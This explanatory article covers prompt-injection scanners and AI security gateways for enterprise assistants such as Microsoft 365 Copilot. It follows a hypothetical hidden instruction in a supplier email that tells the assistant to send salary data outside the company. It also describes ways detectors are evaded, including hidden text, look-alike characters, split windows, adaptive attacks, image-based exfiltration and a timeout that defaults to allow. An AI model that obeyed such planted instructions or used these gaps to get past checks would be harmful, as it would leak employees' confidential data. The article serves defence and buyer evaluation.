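# Third-party AI security gateways and prompt-injection scanners for enterprise assistants

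## What do AI security gateways and prompt-injection scanners do?

An AI security gateway is a product that sits between a company's employees, its AI assistants, and the models and tools behind them, inspecting the traffic and applying rules to it. Most gateways contain a scanner, which is software that judges whether text contains a prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has slipped into the text to make an AI system do something its user never asked for. Companies buy these products to protect enterprise assistants, which are AI systems that answer and act for employees using company mail, chats, files and other connected data. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot, showed that the risk was real. That same year, established security firms bought many of the startups that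 made scanners and gateways.

### How an assistant answers a request

When an employee types a request into an app such as Outlook, Copilot first searches the employee's data and adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The added material can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, customer accounts, attachments and the web, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* Copilot then sends the enlarged request to a large language model, the text-predicting system that writes the answer. Microsoft says that Copilot afterward runs security, compliance and privacy checks on the answer and generates any commands for the app.

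Some assistants repeat this loop many times for one request. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output and feeds the result into the next prompt. The model can act only by producing a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as searching files or sending an email. The surrounding software runs the function and passes back the result. Retrieved content includes the emails, documents, web pages and tool results that the assistant fetches during this process.

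Copilot can access only the data that the signed-in employee is allowed to see. An attacker who manages to steer Copilot is limited to the same data, but that can still include sensitive records, such as salaries, if the employee works in payroll.

### Why a stranger's email can act as an instruction

The assistant combines the outside text with the user's request and sends both to the model (Microsoft, 2025). If an attacker wrote part of that text, the model may treat that part as a legitimate instruction.

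Older software has a remedy for this kind of mix-up. A database can receive a command separately from its data, so that nothing a customer types into a web form runs as a command. But a language model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. Programmers learned to prevent database injection almost completely, but he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

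Developers label each part of the prompt, for example as the user's words or a tool result, and train models to respect the labels, but the labels are weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which source the model is attributing a text to. In one model, text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label registered as 88% user and 9% tool. The paper also reports 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, which succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about the source was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

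### The supplier's email

In a hypothetical case, a payroll manager asks her assistant to summarise the day's mail. One of the forty messages is from a supplier about a changed delivery date. It also contains an instruction, which she cannot see on her screen, for the assistant to send the company's salary data to an outside address. The supplier may be dishonest, or someone may have broken into its mailbox.

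The assistant fetches all forty messages, adds them to the payroll manager's request and sends the whole text to the model. The model should usually treat the odd passage as more mail to summarise, or ignore it. If it follows the passage instead, it makes a tool call to search for the salary file. The permission check passes because the manager is allowed to open that file. The search returns the file's contents to the model, which makes a second tool call to try to email them out. The manager may still get a good summary and notice nothing. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim makes no mistake and does nothing beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

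A scanner is only one of several things that could break this chain. Microsoft states that Copilot asks for the user's approval before actions such as sending an email, so the manager should at least be asked to approve the second tool call. Approval does not cover every way data can leave, however. Microsoft's 2025 account of these attacks notes that a link or an image in the assistant's reply can also carry data to an outside server, and that an image can do so without a click. The wording of the request also matters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that a very broad instruction, such as one to review all mail and take whatever action seems necessary, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The payroll manager asked only for a summary, so it is harder to pass off a file search as part of the task.

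Attackers have aims besides theft. NIST lists attacks that make an assistant produce false summaries, attacks that stop it from using some of its functions, and malicious emails that make it send similar emails to everyone in the victim's address book.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The supplier's email is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the assistant retrieves, without using the assistant. The victim here is the payroll manager. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the application developer's. The party at risk is then usually the company that runs the application.

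Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak aims to get past the restrictions on what a model will say, for example to obtain dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse to give. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", objects to using the terms this way. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the prompt combines trusted and untrusted text. The salary request contains nothing that a safety filter would flag as offensive, because emailing a file is a normal office task and the only problem is who asked for it.

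Vendors classify prompt attacks differently. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an article for Microsoft, uses "jailbreak" for all direct attacks. The techniques also overlap, since an attacker can put a jailbreak inside an indirect injection. A buyer who reads that a product catches a certain share of "prompt attacks" should ask which kind. A high score on jailbreaks that users type into a chat window is weak evidence that the product will catch hidden passages in business mail.

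The distinction also determines what a scanner has to check. If an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, a product that checks only what employees type would correctly classify the request as harmless but miss any malicious instructions in the emails. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, therefore advised companies in June to filter every input before it reaches the model, as Gartner (2026) reported from its security conference.

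### Scanners, gateways and built-in filters

A scanner on its own only flags suspected prompt injections. Microsoft, for example, sells a scanner called Prompt Shields to customers who build their own AI applications. When it flags something, the customer's application is responsible for blocking the text or taking some other defensive action.

A gateway takes that action. In *What Is an AI Gateway?*, the vendor Palo Alto Networks describes how. An application sends its request to the gateway, which checks for personal data, company policy violations and prompt injections, and blocks or flags any request that fails. The gateway then chooses a permitted model, forwards the request, checks the response and records the exchange. This works only if the traffic passes through the gateway. A company can arrange that for an application it has built, but Copilot does its grounding inside Microsoft's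 service, where customers don't have the same freedom to reroute it.

A product called a gateway does not necessarily include a scanner. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Gateways Reviews and Ratings* defines AI gateways as intermediaries between applications and AI services that provide a central point for security, governance and monitoring. The 25 products it lists range from F5's AI Guardrails, a security product, to general traffic-management software from Google and IBM.

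A built-in filter is a scanner that the assistant's vendor runs inside its own service. Microsoft has classifiers in Copilot that look for indirect injections at several layers, and OpenAI also scans for injections in its products. A third-party scanner for Copilot therefore adds a second check to Microsoft's. The two may have access to different data, because the third-party scanner can only check what the vendor exposes. The vendor also decides how the built-in filter behaves, while a third-party product usually lets the customer set rules and apply them across assistants from several vendors.

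A second scanner helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, which isn't guaranteed. NIST cautions that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the models they protect. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

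### What else the buyer gets

Injection scanning is often a small part of the purchase. The data sheet for AI Defense, a product from the network company Cisco, gives an idea of the spread:

- It finds the AI models and agents running in a company's cloud accounts, including ones that nobody approved.
- It checks model files and tool servers for malicious code before developers use them.
- It attacks the company's own AI applications automatically, to find weaknesses.
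- It blocks personal details, payment card numbers, health information and source code from leaking through prompts and replies.
- It restricts which tools an agent may call, and shows violations on a dashboard.

Cisco has a separate product to keep employees from using unapproved outside chatbots, a practice the industry calls shadow AI. Palo Alto Networks also helps control costs with team budgets and cheaper models for simple tasks, and it switches to another provider when one has an outage. In *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which advised security chiefs on the 2025 acquisitions, the research firm Forrester first recommended finding out where the company uses generative AI.

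Some of these jobs help against injections indirectly. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. In the payroll case, a log would show a search for the salary file in a session that began with a request for a mail summary. Rules on tool calls could have stopped that search even if nobody had recognised the email as malicious.

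Microsoft also sells its own leak prevention for Copilot and keeps audit logs for 180 days with its standard audit service or a year with the premium one. A company that uses only Copilot may therefore already pay for much of what a gateway offers. A company with a dozen assistants from different vendors has a better reason to want these functions in one place. Neither these functions nor a buyer's satisfaction with the dashboard shows how well the gateway's scanner detects injections.

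### How to measure a scanner

Vendors and researchers report results with a handful of terms. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injections that the scanner flags | It flags 180 of 200 injections: 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the scanner wrongly flags | It flags 50 of 10,000 harmless emails: 0.5% |
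| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that reach their goal | 3 of 200 malicious emails get salary data out: 1.5% |
| Static test | Test on a fixed collection of known attacks | The scanner flags 950 of 1,000 stored attacks: 95% |
| Adaptive attack | Attack revised in response to the particular defence it faces | Attackers rewrite those 950 until 570 get through, so the scanner now stops 380 of 1,000: 38% |

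The first two rates are best read together, because a scanner that flags every email has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. In practice, a scanner gives each text a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which a text counts as an injection. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists blocked legitimate actions among the trade-offs.

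Detection rate and attack success rate measure different things, so the 90% and the 1.5% in the table could describe the same system. For example, if the scanner misses 20 of 200 malicious emails, its detection rate is 90%. If the model ignores 12 of those 20 and acts on the other eight, but the employee refuses approval for five, three attacks succeed, which is 1.5% of the 200. That 1.5% is the chance for a single email. If an attacker sends 100 emails, each with that chance independently of the rest, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 78%.

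Each study also uses its own definition of a successful attack, and percentages based on different definitions cannot sensibly be compared. Ye and colleagues use two definitions in one paper. An attack succeeded in their chat experiment when the model went along with a harmful request, and in their agent experiment when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server.

The gap between static tests and adaptive attacks matters most for security products, because real attackers can change their wording and try again. NIST warns that current evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve. To get closer to those conditions, Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants tried to get injections past a set of defences. The contest produced a dataset of over 370,000 prompts.

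## How does a scanner decide that a text contains an injection?

A scanner has to extract an email's text, clean up the characters and split long messages into pieces before it can score the email, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. These steps matter as much as the model, because the model cannot detect an injection in text that never reaches it.

### From an email to a verdict

Suppose the supplier's email from the payroll example, with its hidden instruction, also contains a long quoted thread. The scanner first extracts the text from the formatted message and its attachments. It needs everything the assistant will pass to its model, including anything the payroll manager can't see. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes academics who hid instructions in their papers in white or very small type, hoping that an AI reviewer would rate the papers highly. A scanner that extracted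 only visible text would miss both those instructions and the supplier's. It would also miss an instruction inside an image, unless other software had converted the image to text.

Keeping the formatting code, however, can make a scanner flag harmless text. Liu (2026) compared fifteen publicly downloadable scanners in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. One of them, PIGuard, wrongly flagged 24.6% of harmless passages from software documentation, and 5.6% after Liu removed the formatting code.

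Next, the scanner normalises the characters. Many characters look alike, and some are invisible. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model can often understand text altered with these characters even when a classifier misreads it. The scanner therefore converts look-alikes to a standard form and removes characters that don't belong in the text. It can't remove every unusual character, because Persian, for example, uses an invisible one in ordinary spelling.

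Many classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, or a little under 400 English words. If the supplier's email is 1,200 tokens long, the scanner must split it into three windows. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide to the company's own scanner, recommends scanning them in parallel. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* instead keeps the first 512 tokens and drops the rest, so the scanner would miss an attacker's instruction further down. Splitting a text can also cut an injection into two harmless-looking halves. To avoid this, a scanner called Sheltron uses overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens.

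In the LongPIBench tests, which used long papers, CVs, code changes and email threads, Liu and colleagues found that most scanners missed more injections with large windows and flagged more harmless documents with small ones. Small windows split a document into more pieces, each of which can trigger a false alarm. If each harmless window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a thread of 20 windows has an 18% chance of at least one.

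Suppose the three windows of the supplier's email score 0.02, 0.91 and 0.04 (all scores here are invented). The scanner usually takes the highest, 0.91, as the email's score. The payroll manager also receives a harmless notice from the IT department telling staff to disregard last month's instructions for claiming travel expenses and follow the new ones. The notice fits in one window, which scores 0.64 because it resembles an attempt to override a model's instructions. With a threshold of 0.5, the scanner flags both emails.

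The product can then block the email, redact it, warn someone or simply log the event. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making AI agents resist injections, ran a scanner on every tool result in its experiments and replaced each flagged result in full with a short notice. This would stop the supplier's instruction, but the payroll manager would also lose the new delivery date. Removing only the malicious passage would keep the date, if the software finds the right passage. When Liu and colleagues tried this on LongPIBench's artificial email threads, attacks still succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 97% without a defence. Logging alone avoids interrupting anyone but doesn't stop the attack.

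### How a small model learns to score text

Protect AI, a security company, released its first injection detector in November 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Both start from DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model with 184 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). DeBERTa converts a text into numbers that capture how the words relate to one another, rather than writing answers. Developers can train it further, or fine-tune it, to sort texts into categories.

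For the second version, Protect AI assembled 22 public datasets and added injections based on research papers, security competitions and feedback from users. Every example carries a label, 0 for harmless or 1 for an injection. For each text the model produces two raw numbers, *h* for harmless and *m* for malicious, and a standard formula turns them into a score:

score = e^m / (e^m + e^h)

If *h* is 1 and *m* is 3, the score is 0.88. The training software then checks the label and calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.13 if the text was an injection and 2.13 if it was harmless. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over the whole dataset. The model is given no definition of an injection, so it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. That may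 differ from what separates malicious mail from ordinary mail in a particular company.

A score of 0.88 does not mean that an email has an 88% chance of being malicious, because attacks may be far more common in the scanner's training set than in a company's mail, which is nearly all harmless.

Meta released its own scanner, Prompt Guard, in July 2024. The "86M" in its name on download sites is about half of Protect AI's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the companies count parameters differently. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) lists 86 million parameters in the main network and another 192 million for the vocabulary, which is large because the model covers many languages, whereas Protect AI's detector handles only English.

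The first Prompt Guard labeled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. "Injection" covered any out-of-place instruction aimed at a language model, and "jailbreak" covered explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. Meta suggested checking outside content for both but users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are supposed to give an assistant instructions.

Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2, which The Hacker News covered in April 2025 (*Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework*). Meta explains in the model card, reproduced in hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, that it had found the label "too broad to be useful". The new version flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. This is a serious limitation for business mail, because the supplier's hidden passage would fall outside what Meta designed the scanner to find if it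 politely asked for the salary file and never mentioned other instructions.

Liu's tests used a threshold at which 1% of harmless texts triggered a false alarm. At that threshold, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks where the injections openly address the AI model they target. It caught only 10% in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with less explicit injections.

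Meta now tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2. Protect AI's model is still available, but newer scanners have surpassed it. Several scanners from 2026 target the material that agents retrieve, whereas the early models were trained mostly on prompts. The table gives Liu's detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

| Scanner | Year | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
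|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 2024 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 2024 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 2025 | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 82.2% | 100.0% |

These are static tests, and adaptive attackers have done far better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks, most of them more than 90% of the time.

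The kind of text a scanner is trained on seems to matter more than the particular attacks in it. PIGuard had been trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, it caught 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of the others. Horizon-Labs, which came first on both benchmarks, had been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that he checked. A company can act on this by fine-tuning a scanner on its own material, as Meta recommends. Euanyu did this for retrieved documents in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M — GEO Injection*.

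The scanner's performance on long texts is harder to judge from these numbers. Liu found that Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged almost no tool results or short passages of ordinary text. A different team, Liu and colleagues, found that it flagged 95% of the harmless email threads in LongPIBench. The extra windows in a long text could hardly explain such a gap on their own, so the two teams may have set the scanner up differently. A buyer with long email threads would have to test the scanner on them.

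Small classifiers are fast and cost little to run. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) estimates 15 to 30 milliseconds per check for Protect AI's model, or 8 to 20 in a compressed form. Meta measured 92 milliseconds for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 19 for the smaller one, on a data-centre chip with a full window of text. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists the smaller model at $0.03 per million tokens. At that price, a dollar would cover about 28,000 emails the length of the supplier's email.

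### Moving the threshold

Many scanners have a default threshold of 0.5. Suppose the supplier also tries a second version of the email, with the hidden instruction worded as a routine request, and this version scores only 0.40.

| Threshold | Supplier's first email (0.91) | Supplier's second email (0.40) | IT notice (0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Flagged | Flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| 0.50 | Flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
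| 0.80 | Flagged | Missed | Passed |
| 0.95 | Missed | Missed | Passed |

A threshold of 0.80 handles the first email and the IT notice correctly. No threshold can catch the second email and let the notice through, because the notice has the higher score. The operator would need a model that scores the second email higher than the notice.

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught roughly three-quarters of the injected tool results in AgentDojo and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until only 1% of the harmless results exceeded it, PIGuard caught 2% of the injections. Some harmless results scored higher than nearly all the attacks. For example, a message confirming a password change got the maximum score of 1.00.

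To choose a threshold, an operator can score a large sample of harmless texts and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them is flagged. The sample has to resemble the real traffic. Protect AI's second version wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, which are lists and records with field names. An operator who tuned it on plain emails would therefore get many more false alarms after connecting it to an agent.

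A company can set different thresholds for different actions. For instance, it could log every text that scores above 0.5 and block only those above 0.9. The IT notice would then be logged but still reach the payroll manager, while the supplier's first email would be blocked.

### Other ways to detect an injection

Fine-tuned classifiers compete with several other methods, which need different inputs and fail in different places.

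| Method | Input | Speed and cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-pattern rules | The text | Almost instant, nearly free | New wording |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The text, in windows | Usually under a tenth of a second per window, cheap | Text unlike its training data |
| Embedding and simple classifier | Numbers that represent the text's meaning | One pass through a small model, cheap | Attacks unlike its training data |
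| Judge model | The text, often with the user's request | One call to a larger model per text | Attacks that its question does not cover |
| Secret-key test | The text and a random key | One call to a larger model per text | Injections that leave the key task undisturbed |
| Masked rerun | The agent's session | Roughly a second run of the agent | Injections that cause no tool call |

Known-pattern rules look for fixed phrases or arrangements of characters. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) reports that defences for language models started with such rules, as older security products did. The rules remain useful because anyone can read them and add a new one within minutes of an attack. Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis report that LlamaFirewall, the security toolkit that includes Prompt Guard 2, lets developers write their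 own rules and that Meta uses the toolkit in production. But an attacker can get past a rule by rewording the instruction, and a security newsletter that quotes a known attack triggers it.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guard uses an embedding model to convert a prompt into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A random forest then classifies the embedding by combining the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the numbers. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, the output is a yes-or-no answer with a probability. The trees need only an ordinary processor, and NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* confirms that the embedding model can run on one too.

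NeMo Guard looks for jailbreaks in what users type, so it is the wrong tool for the supplier's email. Galinkin and Sablotny, who developed the method at NVIDIA, trained and tested it on 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. On the prompts held back for testing, the best version missed 22% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the other prompts. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of user messages, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. A business email with one malicious sentence would probably be even harder to catch, because the method represents the whole text with a single embedding.

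A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections. It can consider the user's request, which most classifiers never receive. The payroll manager asked for a summary, so a judge could recognize that a request for salary data is out of place. Liu gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and a tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Liu computed the score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. At a 1% false-positive rate, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than either Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, which are over 20 times smaller.

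How well a language-model judge detects injections depends largely on the question it is asked. On BIPIA, one judge caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and he did not test other wordings. Attackers can also write text addressed to the judge, which is one reason NIST warns about detectors built on language models.

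Judges can be fast if developers train them for the job and keep their answers short. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median delays ranging from 14 milliseconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 72 milliseconds for one with 8 billion. A judge can also check the assistant instead of the incoming text. One LlamaFirewall component inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal, but this works only where the security product can see that reasoning.

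Researchers have also tried testing what a text does to a model. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a detector that asks a language model to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows. It then adds the suspect email. If the answer doesn't contain the key, something in the email has probably distracted the model, and the detector flags it. Because the key is random, the attacker can't include the right answer in the email. However, long harmless texts can also distract the model. On LongPIBench's collection of real corporate emails, DataSentinel missed 7% of the injections and wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless threads. Liu and colleagues had helped develop DataSentinel, so bias against the method probably doesn't explain these results.

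*MELON* (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent's actions. It runs the agent a second time with the same retrieved content but a neutral prompt in place of the user's request, then compares the two runs' tool calls. In the payroll case, the first run searches for the salary file. If the second run does too, without a request to summarise mail, the email must have prompted the search. The two runs may make the same call at different steps, so MELON keeps a record of the second run's earlier calls. It treats two calls as matching if their similarity passes a threshold.

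This method doesn't need to recognise malicious wording, but it requires control over the agent and roughly twice as much computing. It would miss an injection that only falsified the delivery date in the summary, because that involves no tool call. If the payroll manager had asked the assistant to carry out the requests in an email, the second run might make the same legitimate calls and raise a false alarm.

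### What the makers disclose

Protect AI publishes its detector, the model it started from and many details of the training data, so customers can run and inspect the detector outside any product. LLM Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts and responses, can use it as its injection scanner, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested it that way. NVIDIA names NeMo Guard's embedding model and type of classifier, and its researchers have described the training data. Meta publishes Prompt Guard 2 and explains the training method, but the training set includes attacks that Meta generated itself.

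Microsoft reveals less about Prompt Shields, the scanner it sells to developers. Hackett and colleagues describe it as a classification model that returns a label but no score. Customers therefore cannot tell whether a text barely crossed the threshold or was an obvious attack, and they cannot set a different threshold.

Liu left commercial online scanners out of his comparison because they are closed. Of the fifteen scanners he could test, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough published training data for him to check whether it included the test questions. A buyer can't make that check on a closed service and has to test it with fresh examples that the vendor is unlikely to have used in training.

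## What can a third-party product see inside an enterprise assistant?

Whether a scanner receives the supplier's email depends on where it is installed and what the assistant's vendor lets it receive. CrowdStrike, a large security company, sells AIDR (AI detection and response), which customers can install in several places. CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* lists what AIDR can monitor, block or redact in each place, and most of the table below follows that list. A "yes" means that the product receives the text, but not necessarily that it analyses it.

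| Position | User's prompt | Retrieved content | Tool call | Reply | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call inside the company's own application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy in front of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser extension | Yes | No | No | Yes | Prompts only |
| Network monitoring on the employee's computer | Yes | No | No | In newer versions | No |
| Copilot Studio hook | Yes | Results of earlier tool calls | Yes | Earlier replies only | Tool calls only |
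| Gateway for tool connections | No | Yes, from connected tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mail or file filter before retrieval | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Logs afterwards | Yes, through an export | Names and identifiers | Files and emails opened | Yes, through an export | No |

### In the company's own software

A company that builds its own assistant has the most freedom to choose where to scan. Its developers can send the forty emails to the scanner one at a time before the model reads them, then scan the tool calls and the reply too. AIDR can block or redact text at each of these points. But developers have to add a check everywhere the application takes in outside text, and anything they miss, such as attachments, goes unscanned.

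A proxy in front of the model avoids that problem, because each request contains everything the model will read. In the payroll case, one request would contain the manager's prompt and all forty emails. If the model answered with a tool call for the salary file, that answer would also pass through the proxy, which could stop it before the application ran the search. But the proxy gets the emails as one large text, and blocking the whole request would leave the manager without her summary. Some gateways also have gaps. For instance, AIDR's connection to Kong doesn't support streaming responses, which appear a few words at a time.

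Neither position is available for Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose traffic customers can't reroute in this way.

### On the employee's computer

A browser extension sees what the employee submits and the reply that comes back. AIDR's extensions can block or redact a prompt, which is useful for keeping confidential data out of outside chatbots, but they only log problems in replies. If the assistant fetches mail on its vendor's servers, the extension would see the manager's harmless request and the later summary, but not the supplier's email.

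CrowdStrike's other method uses a program on a Windows computer to read the traffic between AI apps and their servers. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* lists the apps covered, including Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and OneNote. AIDR logs the prompts, and also the replies if the program is version 8.10 or later. With this method, AIDR cannot block anything, ignores file attachments and receives no events larger than 1 MiB. If the payroll manager asked for her summary on a phone or a Mac, this method would produce no record.

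### Between the assistant and its tools

Many assistants connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A gateway on these connections passes along each tool call and its result. AIDR's version can block or redact both, and it can check the tool descriptions given to the model, where attackers can also hide instructions.

If the payroll manager's assistant fetched her mail this way, the gateway would receive the supplier's email as part of a tool result and could remove it before it reached the model. The gateway would also receive the search for the salary file if the file tool used the gateway too. It would not receive the manager's prompt, which asked only for a summary, so a salary search from someone in payroll would look normal.

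AIDR can reject tool results that are too large, according to Aembit's *CrowdStrike AIDR Content Security*, a guide to connecting another company's gateway to AIDR. Retrying doesn't help because the content is still the same size. Aembit suggests limiting how many results a tool returns. For example, an assistant might fetch ten emails at a time instead of forty.

### Before the assistant retrieves anything

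A mail filter receives the supplier's email before any other product does, perhaps hours before the manager asks for her summary. That leaves time for a slower scan, and the filter can hold the message back if it finds something. But it has to scan every incoming email, including many that no assistant will ever retrieve, with no information about what users will later ask. A false alarm also does more harm here, because an employee loses a real email rather than a line in a summary.

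A mail filter also covers only mail. It doesn't check text that a malicious employee adds to a shared document, or text on a web page the assistant opens. A scanner for stored files could check the document but would have to check it again after every edit.

### The Copilot Studio hook

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building custom agents, lets customers connect those agents to an outside security service. Microsoft calls this feature external threat detection. Suppose the company has built a payroll agent with three tools, which read mail, search files and send mail. Before using a tool, the agent sends details of the planned action to the security service, which allows or blocks it. If the action is blocked, the agent stops and notifies the user, according to Microsoft's setup guide.

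Microsoft lists what the agent sends each time in a separate guide for developers:

- the user's latest message and recent chat history
- the agent's reason for choosing the tool
- the results of earlier tool calls
- the tool's name, description and parameters
- the values the agent plans to give the tool, such as an email's recipient
- identifiers for the agent, the user, the company and whatever event started the agent

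The chat history, the agent's reason and the earlier results are optional in this format, so a security service may not always receive them. If the agent includes them, the payroll attack would produce three messages.

| Planned tool call | Values for the tool | Useful context in the same message |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's mail | Today's date | The manager's request for a summary |
| Search the company's files | A search for salary data | The request, plus forty emails including the hidden instruction |
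| Send an email | An outside address and the salary data | The request, the forty emails and the search results |

The model has already read the supplier's email by the time the second message goes out, so the security service cannot block the email. The service can still stop the salary search, and it has good evidence for doing so because the message contains both the manager's request and the email that prompted the search.

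A larger gap comes after the last tool call, because Copilot Studio contacts the security service before a tool runs but not afterward. If the supplier's instruction only changes the delivery date in the summary, the agent needs no further tool, so Copilot Studio doesn't contact the service again. The same is true if the agent puts confidential data into a link or an image in its reply.

Microsoft's Defender security researchers describe a similar attack in an article. An agent automatically processes every email sent to a company's invoice address. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's internal reference material and email back the results. Defender, Microsoft's own security product, uses the hook to block the search before it runs. In another example, a malicious insider plants instructions in a shared document, and Defender blocks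 only the outgoing email, after the agent has read a confidential file. The data stays inside the company in both cases, but these are illustrations rather than tests, and the article gives no detection rate.

Defender also raises an alert when it blocks a suspicious tool call. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the alerts appear in the Defender portal only if the company has connected Microsoft 365 to Defender. Without that connection, Defender still blocks the calls.

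### What happens after one second

The security service has one second to respond. If it misses that limit, the agent goes ahead with the tool call by default, but an administrator can choose to block the query instead.

Microsoft's guides are inconsistent about this choice. According to the setup guide, the setting covers both errors and late answers, but a note in the same guide says the agent proceeds after one second and doesn't mention the setting. The developer guide also treats a late answer as "allow". According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, Copilot Studio applies whatever the administrator chose, which supports the setup guide's first description. The note probably describes the default. A company that depends on blocking could check this with a test service that deliberately answers late. The setup steps include no option for extending the one-second limit.

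One second is enough to check a short text but may not be enough to check everything in the message. Suppose each of the forty emails is as long as the supplier's and fills three windows. At the 92 milliseconds per window that Meta measured for its larger scanner, checking all 120 windows one after another would take 11 seconds. The service could check them in parallel or save its verdicts from earlier messages, but either would make it more complicated to run. If the service takes too long, the default setting has the same effect as approving everything.

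The hook also doesn't cover what Microsoft calls classic agents, which follow conversation paths and steps that a person wrote in advance, whereas newer agents let a model choose the tools as they run. An injection is less able to divert an agent with fixed steps, but a company with both kinds can't assume that a product connected to the hook covers all its agents.

Microsoft released the hook as a public preview on September 4, 2025, and planned general availability for June 2026. In February 2026, the setup guide still included a warning that preview features "aren't meant for production use". By June, the developer guide had no such warning. This is consistent with the planned release but doesn't confirm it, so a buyer should ask Microsoft whether the hook now comes with normal support.

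### How CrowdStrike and its competitors use the hook

CrowdStrike built AIDR on technology from Pangea, a startup it bought in 2025. AIDR receives the whole message from Copilot Studio but, according to CrowdStrike, analyses only the tool's name and the values passed to it. This limit matters a great deal for indirect injections. In the payroll case, AIDR would analyse a file search for salary data but not the manager's request or the supplier's email. It could stop the search only with a general rule, such as one that bars this agent from ever looking for salary files.

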